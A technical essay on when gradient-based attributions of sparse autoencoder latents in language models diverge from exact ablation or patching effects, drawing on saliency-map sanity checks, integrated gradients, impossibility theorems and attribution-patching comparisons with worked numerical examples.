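# When gradient attributions of sparse autoencoder features mislead

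## Sparse autoencoders, gradients and what faithfulness means

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the next layer computes from these vectors. In Pythia-70M, a small public model that interpretability researchers often use, each vector holds 512 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it can rise for several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction stands for one recognisable concept, such as a plural subject or an angry tone.

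With such a dictionary, a researcher can ask which entries caused a particular output. The direct test is to remove one entry from the activation and run the model again. This takes a separate run for every entry, and the largest dictionaries have millions, so many researchers use gradients instead, which estimate the effect of every removal at once. These estimates are often good, but they can also be far too small, far too large or wrong in sign, and a researcher can't detect these errors from the estimate alone.

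### How an SAE rewrites an activation

A latent is one unit of an SAE, with its own direction and activation. The word "feature" here means the concept that people take a latent to represent, though this interpretation may be wrong.

The encoder half of the SAE starts from an activation vector x and computes a score for each latent i:

pᵢ = eᵢ · x + cᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. A selection rule then turns the encoder scores into activations zᵢ and sets most of them to zero. The decoder half adds up what remains:

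x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, usually of length one, and b is a learned constant vector. The SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on Pythia-70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits* have 32,768 latents, 64 times as many as the 512 numbers in each vector they reconstruct.

Three selection rules are common. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU for language models and compared it with the alternatives. The table applies each rule to the same four scores.

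| Rule | Latents that stay active | Scores 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | every latent with a positive score | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU | every latent whose score exceeds its own learned threshold (here 0.5) | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| TopK | the k latents with the largest positive scores (here k = 1) | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two newer rules, JumpReLU and TopK, remove weak positive scores because these often mean nothing, and leave strong scores untouched. A ReLU SAE keeps the weak scores unless training pushes them down, usually with a penalty on the sum of the activations, which also shrinks activations that should be large. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) could drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

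When a ReLU latent switches on, its activation rises continuously from zero. A JumpReLU latent instead jumps from zero to its threshold, and a TopK latent jumps to the current cutoff. In the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, only 16 of the 32,768 latents are active at each token, and an intervention at one layer can change which 16 are active at the next, as Li (2026) measured in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

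No SAE reconstructs an activation x perfectly. Its reconstruction x̂ leaves an error ε, so that x = x̂ + ε. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activation, and Li measured 12.5% and 14.8% for a public pair of SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. How large the error seems depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions. This recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by zeroing the activation, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Part of what causes an output can therefore lie in ε, which the latents' scores don't include.

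### From a gradient to an attribution

Let F be a single number from the end of the model, for example the log probability of the next token. The gradient of F with respect to the activation vector, written g, lists how fast F changes when each entry of x changes a little. To get from there to a latent, write the activation out in full:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b + ε

Now raise one zᵢ by a small amount t and hold everything else fixed, the error included. The activation moves by t times dᵢ, so F moves by about t(g · dᵢ). The gradient with respect to the latent is therefore

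∂F/∂zᵢ = g · dᵢ

The encoder drops out of the gradient of the model after the SAE. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that the discontinuity in thresholds such as JumpReLU's affects the value an intervention starts from but does not change this gradient.

A slope is not yet a contribution. Setting a latent of activation z to zero, a zero ablation, subtracts z times d from the activation. If the slope stayed constant on the way, F would change by −z(g · d). Researchers usually report the opposite of this change, so that the score describes what the latent added:

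attribution = z(g · d)

A positive attribution means that the latent raised the output and that removing it should lower the output. For example, if g = (2, −1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and z = 3, the slope is g · d = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and the attribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so ablating the latent should lower F by 1.2.

Signs cause confusion because many papers work with a loss, which falls as the output becomes more likely. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) take g as the gradient of the loss and put a minus sign in front of the product, so a positive score still marks a latent that helped to produce the completion. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) instead flip the sign of the measured ablation effect before comparing it with the attribution. Either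 approach works, but a comparison that omits the flip will rate a perfect method as completely wrong.

Replacing the latent's value with a baseline z′ instead of zero changes the attribution to (z − z′)(g · d). In mean ablation, z′ is the latent's average, and if the latent is active at several tokens, one sums the products over those tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a variant of mean ablation that skips the encoder. They replace z − z′ with the projection of the whole activation onto d minus the average projection, so their score also includes whatever other latents contribute along the same direction.

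The slope, the attribution and the measured effect of a latent are different quantities. The slope g · d is the output's sensitivity to a latent, whether or not the latent is active. An inactive latent may have the steepest slope in the dictionary but contributes nothing on this input, since z is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe this as the difference between latents that could cause a completion and latents that did. To measure the effect instead of estimating it from gradients, researchers can ablate the latent, patch in its value from another input, or steer by adding a multiple of d to the activation while the model runs.

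Each experiment has its own first-order estimate. For steering with a multiple s, the estimate is s(g · d), which does not depend on z. Steering with a latent can therefore have a large effect even when ablating it would change nothing. For the same reason, one experiment is an indirect check on the estimate for another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing select latents by attribution, which approximates a mean ablation, and then test them by steering. Success in that test shows that the selection finds useful latents, but not how close each score was to the ablation effect it approximates.

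### Why researchers use an estimate at all

An exact test needs a separate forward pass, a complete run of the model, for each latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so testing one completion would take 2 million runs. A single backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse, gives g for every token. Multiplying g by the matrix of decoder directions then gives every latent's slope in one step.

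Several layers make matters worse. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, considered testing every latent of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at every position. With 26 layers, about 16,000 latents per layer and 100 tokens, that comes to some 42 million tests for each prompt. (The paper prints 4.2 million, which is a tenth of the product of its own factors.)

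Such counts overstate how many runs plain zero ablation needs, because zeroing an inactive latent does nothing. With 16 active latents at each of 100 tokens, an exact sweep of one layer takes 1,600 runs. That is practical for one prompt on a small model, but not for thousands of prompts and dozens of layers of a large model. Inactive latents also can't be skipped when the baseline isn't zero, because other baselines can switch them on.

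The same economy motivated the best-known gradient estimate in the field. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and records what happens to the output. Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the log probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the output. If the patch changes the activation from x to x + δ, then

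true effect = F(x + δ) − F(x)

estimate = g · δ

Nanda introduced the estimate as *Attribution Patching*, a linear approximation to activation patching. It scores every component of the model using two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. For a latent, δ is (z′ − z)d, where z′ is the latent's value on the other input. The sign convention is the reverse of the one used for the attribution above, because this estimate describes the effect of the patch rather than the latent's existing effect.

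In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) confirm that the compute needed for exhaustive patching grows in proportion to the number of components. They also identify two classes of failure in the gradient estimate, both of which can make it miss important components. Marks and colleagues find the estimate accurate for most latents and error terms, but too low in the first MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) and in the early residual stream (the running sum of all layers' outputs).

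### What happens on a plateau

All of these formulas assume that the slope is constant between the actual value and the baseline. This assumption fails most clearly under saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as a flattening of the model's output around the input. The gradient there is close to zero, even though a large change to the input would change the output substantially.

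A sigmoid illustrates this. Suppose the output is F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, where z is a latent's activation. At z = 6, the output is 0.9975. Ablating the latent to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, so the latent's true contribution is 0.4975.

| Estimate of the contribution | Value |
| --- | --- |
| True effect, by running the function again | 0.4975 |
| Gradient at 6, times 6 | 0.015 |
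| Gradient at 0, times 6 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two gradients, times 6 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, six midpoints | 0.4976 |

At 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, and the estimate is about 3% of the true value. At 0 the curve is steepest, with a slope of 0.25, and the estimate is three times the true value, which is more than the whole range of the output. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred because the gradients come from different runs, and a reader of the finished attribution may never notice which run was used. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) averages the gradients from both ends, a refinement that takes little extra compute, but the result here is still 1.5 times the true value.

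Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even starker case. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is exactly flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance whatever, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at every point on the straight path from the baseline to the actual value and averages. For a single latent:

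IG = (z − z′) × average of ∂F/∂z along the path from z′ to z

For one variable, this is the fundamental theorem of calculus: the slope, added up over the path, equals the total change. For the sigmoid, the exact total is 0.4975. In practice one samples the gradient at a limited number of points, and the choice of points can change the result noticeably. Six gradients at the midpoints 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5 give 0.4976. Ten evenly spaced points that include 0 but leave out 6, as in the formula of Marks and colleagues, give 0.57. The summation rule of Sundararajan and colleagues includes 6 but leaves out the baseline, 0, and needs about 30 points to come within 5% of the exact total. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the actual difference in output, and adding points if they do not.

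Integrated gradients reportedly needs 20 to 300 points for typical networks and up to 1,000 for a translation model, and each point requires another gradient computation. Latents require even more computation, because a latent in an early layer influences those in later layers and the two cannot share a path. Marks and colleagues note that the extra compute scales with the number of points and the depth of the computation, and they could use ten points because their models were small. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that integrated gradients takes roughly 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

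Sundararajan and colleagues prove that when several latents move along the path together, their attributions add up to the total change, a property called completeness. But each latent's share can still differ from the effect of ablating it alone. One of their examples is the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller value, so it receives the entire change of 1 and x₂ receives nothing. Setting only x₂ to zero also lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₂'s attribution of 0 is wrong as an estimate of its ablation effect.

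### Faithful to what?

Xie and Al-Moubayed cite the usual definition of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model really reached its decision. That is a reasonable aim but hard to measure. Under a narrower, testable definition, an attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches the effect of a stated intervention on a stated output, relative to a stated baseline. If any of these is missing, a claim of faithfulness has no definite truth value, as the sigmoid example shows.

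Measuring a different output can remove the 97% error without any change to the latent or the model. If the model's final step is the sigmoid and the researcher measures its input, the logit, instead of the resulting probability, ablation lowers the measured value from 6 to 0. The gradient estimate is 1 × 6 = 6, which is exact. This is one reason the guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* favours the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere, and the log probability of one answer can saturate too.

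The baseline matters as much. Suppose the latent's average activation is 5. Mean ablation then moves it from 6 to 5, so the latent contributes 0.004 to the probability relative to its usual level, and 0.4975 relative to its absence. An attribution that matches one of these values will differ from the other by a factor of more than a hundred.

Interventions with the same name can also differ. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of activation patching in the literature and little agreement on which output measure to use or how to construct the second input. With SAEs, researchers must also choose whether to keep the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues keep it and add the edit to the original activation. Xie and Al-Moubayed feed the model the edited reconstruction without the error, so they compare the result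 with a run on the unedited reconstruction. If they had compared it with the ordinary run, they would have attributed the damage from the missing error to the latent.

Marks and colleagues use the word for something else again, the quality of a whole circuit, meaning a chosen set C of latents and error terms. They set everything outside C to its average and compute

faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

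where m(C) is the average output with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is that of the model with everything at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's output. It does not certify the separate attributions that went into choosing the circuit, because a set can contain all the important latents while their scores are out of order or wrong by a constant factor.

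Xie and Al-Moubayed score importance and direction separately. Importance is whether the latents with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, also have the largest effects. Direction is whether the sign of an attribution correctly shows that the latent raised or lowered the output. Suppose three latents have true effects of +3, −2 and +1. The attributions +3, +2 and +1 have the right sizes but one wrong sign. The attributions +1, −2 and +3 have the right signs but reverse the order of the largest and the smallest. Which mistake is worse depends on how the attributions will be used. A wrong sign is tolerable in a shortlist for further experiments, but not when choosing a harmful latent to suppress. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, some methods passed the importance test and failed the directional one, and others did the reverse.

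Errors also differ in whether more data will cure them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average attributions over tokens and prompts, which reduces the noise that comes from the particular wording of a prompt. If such errors are independent and centred on zero, an average over 100 prompts cuts their typical size to a tenth. The error from a curved function behaves differently. Zhang and Wang write the error of attribution patching as

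F(x + δ) − F(x) − g · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H collects the second derivatives of F, that is, how fast the slope itself changes. Nothing on the right-hand side is random. The same model with the same patch gives the same error every time. In the sigmoid example, with the gradient at 6, the curvature term supplies only 0.044 of the missing 0.483 and the remainder supplies the rest, because the step from 6 to 0 is long and crosses a bend. If the latent sits near 6 on every prompt, an average over a thousand prompts will still be near 0.015.

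Saturation can change the ranking of latents because it shrinks the scores of the strongest contributors most, whereas a bias that shrank every score by the same proportion would preserve the ranking. A second latent, with activation 1 and its own sigmoid, has a true contribution of 0.231 and a gradient attribution of 0.197, so the estimate is decent. The latent with activation 6 contributes more than twice as much, but its attribution of 0.015 ranks it far below the weaker one. A larger sample of similar prompts would not correct the order.

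## Image saliency maps that did not depend on the trained model

The first well-documented failures of gradient explanations come from image classifiers, where researchers wanted to explain an output in terms of pixels instead of latents. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score, such as the score for "dog". Their classifier was a convolutional network, in which each unit applies a small filter to one patch of the layer below. Near a given image, they approximated the class score S with a linear formula:

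S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the gradient of the score at that image. A pixel's brightness on the saliency map is the absolute value of its entry in w or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across its three channels.

Such a map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. It marks the pixels where a small change affects the score the most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these to lie on the object. To check, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, had learned from labelled object locations. So the maps carry information about where objects are. But a map that locates a dog doesn't prove that the network relied on the dog, since it could also have used the grass around it.

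### Why the maps looked noisy

The maps were speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side for no visible reason. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) identified a likely cause in deep ReLU networks. They built random networks that turn one number into another, with 200 units per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

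The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network that contain only active units. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then half the units active for one input are inactive for the other, so only 1 in 2ᴸ of the paths through L layers that are active for the first input is also active for the second. The correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 at ten layers. Residual networks, where each layer adds its result to a running sum, lose this correlation much more slowly. With the usual rescaling of activations, the predicted correlation at 100 layers is 0.1, and it rises to 0.7 if each layer's contribution is reduced to a tenth.

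Balduzzi and colleagues proved this for random weights and expect the effect to weaken during training. They also compared gradients between inputs, not between the pixels of one picture, so their result only partly explains the speckle. But it does reveal a problem that is almost the reverse of saturation. Each gradient is the exact slope at its own point, but if the slope is different a short distance away, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of any change of ordinary size.

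### Two ways to a cleaner picture

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. With plain gradients, this estimates the average slope around the image instead of the slope at the image. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the method was a response to both saturation and fluctuating gradients. But it helps little on a wide plateau. In the sigmoid example with a latent at 6, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the gradient estimate only from 3% to about 5% of the true contribution. Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to the out-of-range copies.

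Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. For example, if an active unit receives a gradient of −2 from the layer above, it passes on −2 in ordinary backpropagation but 0 in guided backpropagation. The final map is therefore no longer the gradient of the class score, but it is sharper. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with maps in which fewer pixels have high importance.

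*Striving for Simplicity* and *SmoothGrad* both supported their methods partly by how the maps looked. The first reported cleaner visualizations than an earlier technique, and the second reported better "visual coherence". A map can have either quality without matching what the network computes.

### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed tests of saliency maps that don't rely on how the maps look. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

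For the weight test, they computed a map from a trained network, replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down, and continued until every layer was random, which took 17 stages in Inception v3, a large image classifier. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They compared each new map with the original by eye and with four similarity measures: rank correlation of the signed pixel values, rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM), and a measure based on edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four averaged close to zero over 50 images.

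The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps of two networks. One was trained on the true labels. The other was trained on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images, this second network could only guess.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
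| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM (gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit stays highlighted |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Outline remains, signs scrambled | Outline remains, signs change |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also failed the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues also describe a network trained on X-rays of children's bones, for which guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map as for a copy with completely random weights. Because both maps show bones, either could pass for an explanation.

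Plain gradients passed the tests, so the failure of guided backpropagation doesn't mean that all gradient methods fail. But passing is weak evidence, because any map that varies with the weights will pass, even random noise that a program generates from them. The tests can show that a method is unsuitable for debugging a model, but not that its maps are correct.

### How the picture survives without the model

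*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the sharp maps with a small convolutional network that has random weights. The network applies many filters w to each image patch y, and the forward ReLU keeps only the filters with w · y > 0. These all point partly in the direction of y, so their average points along y.

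In the ordinary backward pass, the layer above multiplies each filter that was active on an image patch by a random weight that is as often negative as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. This leaves a positive mixture of filters that all have a positive dot product with the patch, so the sum approximates the patch. Together, these sums reconstruct the image, whichever class score the calculation began from.

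The copy is good because each filter covers a small patch and there are many filters. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When they connected every hidden unit to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

Training changes which patches remain in the map. Filters in a trained network respond to patterns such as edges, so featureless patches drop out and the map becomes a clean outline. The map still depends very little on the class. Using VGG-16, a trained classifier, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The two maps differed much more with plain gradients than with guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby,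 a kind of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map considerably but left the guided map almost the same.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input keep the image's outline because both multiply a gradient by the input. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 0, 5) and two unrelated gradients, (3, −2, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 4, −2). The products are (0, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 0, −10). Without their signs, both maps rank the pixels identically, with the fourth pixel highest. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input dominates such products, especially when most of the image is black.

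The attribution of an SAE latent, z(g · d), is a product of the same kind, and SAE activations are sparser than most pictures. If 16 of 32,768 latents are active, two attributions from unrelated gradients agree on 32,752 zeros. A comparison across the whole dictionary can therefore show close agreement even if the gradients are useless, and only the scores of the active latents are informative.

### Objections to the randomization tests

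*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and the distribution of the images. If each image shows a single object on a plain background, that object may appear both in a good map for the trained network and in an uninformative map for a random one. The paper therefore used images with several objects and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer either method.

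This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues. Networks trained on different tasks can learn different convolutional filters, and these determine which image patches remain in the map. A guided map can show what a network's filters respond to and still fail to distinguish one class from another. Explaining why the network answered "panda" and not "busby" requires a map that distinguishes those classes.

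The result also depends on the similarity measure. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the structural similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high after randomization, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out cases where the measures distinguished maps that looked alike. The method is clearly sensitive to the weights when the signs matter, but it does badly if a researcher will use only the sizes of the scores, because the correlation of absolute values is then the relevant measure.

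Later work has mostly confirmed the original division. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the backward gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized, though the similarity scores come from only ten examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture that language models also use. After randomization, the maps had little rank correlation with the originals, but the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, was higher. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, though the paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses.

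### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many subsets of the other features, have mathematical guarantees that plain gradients lack. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of these guarantees don't help with a common question: how does the output respond when one feature moves a little? A "feature" in their theorem is an input to the model, such as a pixel. The theorem has four conditions:

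- The method is complete, with the total change measured from the average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously within a distance δ of its present value and somewhat beyond, and the baseline gives some probability to values in that outer zone.
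- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under test near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours.

Now let someone decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the first is present, and both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

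specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A one-variable example shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Model A is f(z) = z. Model B rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at z = 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give z the same attribution in both models, f(1) − f(0) = 1. But a small increase in z from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because it is +1 for A and −1 for B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects local sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough.

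In both models, however, the attribution of 1 equals the effect of ablating z to 0. The theorem shows that a score for removing a feature can't safely be used to predict the effect of small changes to it, not that integrated gradients misjudge removal. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant.

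Because a worst case in a rich class of models may not resemble a network trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, reran the model, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The plain gradient therefore predicted poorly how a model would respond to a 10% change in a pixel, even though it passes the randomization tests.

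Their alternative is to run the model many times. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network. Training on artificial data doesn't fully solve this, because a network can reach perfect accuracy without using everything its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% accuracy but ignored the objects in the centre of the picture. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

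Zhang and colleagues' main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. One part detects exact colour values and another counts the matches. Each pixel of the winning colour counts equally towards the answer, each pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the background contributes nothing. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by its overlap with this known map of contributions and set the pass mark at 0.5.

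Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the usual black, (0, 0, 0), though the two colours look almost identical. This is largely because x − x′ is zero for every background pixel with the true baseline, so the pixel's attribution must be zero whatever the gradient is. With black, the difference is 20, so background pixels can receive nonzero attributions. The good result depends partly on knowing in advance which pixels are irrelevant. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even for neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

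Zhang and colleagues also tested a popular check on attributions, which alters pixels in order of their attribution scores and records how the output changes. They built a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when given a colour it was not designed to handle, as a trained network may do with unfamiliar input. They then ranked the attribution methods by three such checks and compared each ranking with the ranking from the known map.

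| Check | Rank correlation, predictable network | Rank correlation, unpredictable network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These networks are artificial, and the experiments don't cover transformers, but the same problem applies to interventions on latents. Setting a latent to zero can create a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary text. The output may change because that combination is unusual rather than because the latent mattered.

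## Attention saturation and cancellation in attribution patching

Researchers can check gradient estimates in a language model against exact activation patching. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 covered attention heads, neurons and the connections between components, but not SAE latents.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives the attention scores a₁, a₂ and so on. A softmax turns these into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

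sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by s.

### Poor estimates that still found the circuit

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to edges, the connections from one component to a later one. Patching an edge changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. The paper's method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

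"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC, an earlier automated search that tests edges by activation patching. It judged both methods by how well they recovered circuits that other researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and should continue with "Jessica". The other two tasks were completing a Python docstring and choosing a number greater than an earlier one. EAP recovered the human circuit best on two of the three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how much the patched predictions differ from the original ones.

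EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is zero for the unpatched model and can't go below zero, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every edge would get a score of 0, however much patching it would change the predictions.

The docstring model was small enough for Syed and colleagues to patch its edges exactly and compare the results with the attribution patching scores. The R² was only 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. They concluded from the best-fit slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't support this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, so two sets of scores with equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.52 give a slope of 0.52. The low slope therefore mostly reflects scatter,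 and halving every score would not have fixed the estimates.

Attribution patching exaggerated the effects of some edges, though. For the most extreme outlier, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its original value to the patched one and recorded the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers. The curve was concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so its initial slope predicted too large a change. Two other outliers behaved the same way. All three edges came from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

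EAP could still find circuits because a circuit search only has to separate a few strong edges from many weak ones. Suppose two edges have true effects of 1.0 and 0.6 and estimates of 0.4 and 1.5, while a thousand others have estimates below 0.2. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.5 and their order is reversed, but the two strong edges still have the highest scores. In the IOI task, only six edges outside the manually identified circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

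Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits identified by humans were also imperfect. A method can match those circuits well without matching activation patching. On the docstring task, running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges did better than EAP alone. But this combination can't recover an important edge that EAP discarded because it estimated the edge's effect to be close to zero.

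### When one token has nearly all the attention

Kramár and colleagues concentrated on false negatives like these, where a component's score is far too low. They ranked components by their gradient estimates and then patched them exactly, starting with the highest score. A score that is too high wastes one run, but a false negative stays hidden unless someone patches nearly everything. For a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, there are 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

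A saturated softmax can cause false negatives. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose keys give scores of 5 and 0, so the first token has an attention weight of 0.993. Patching that token's key then lowers its score by 6, to −1.

| | Weight on the first token | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the patch | 0.993 | |
| After the patch, exact | 0.269 | −0.72 |
| After the patch, gradient estimate | 0.953 | −0.04 |

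The slope of the weight with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), or 0.0066 here, so the estimated change in the weight is 0.0066 × (−6), or about −0.04. Most of the attention actually moves to the other token, and the estimate is only about an eighteenth of the true change.

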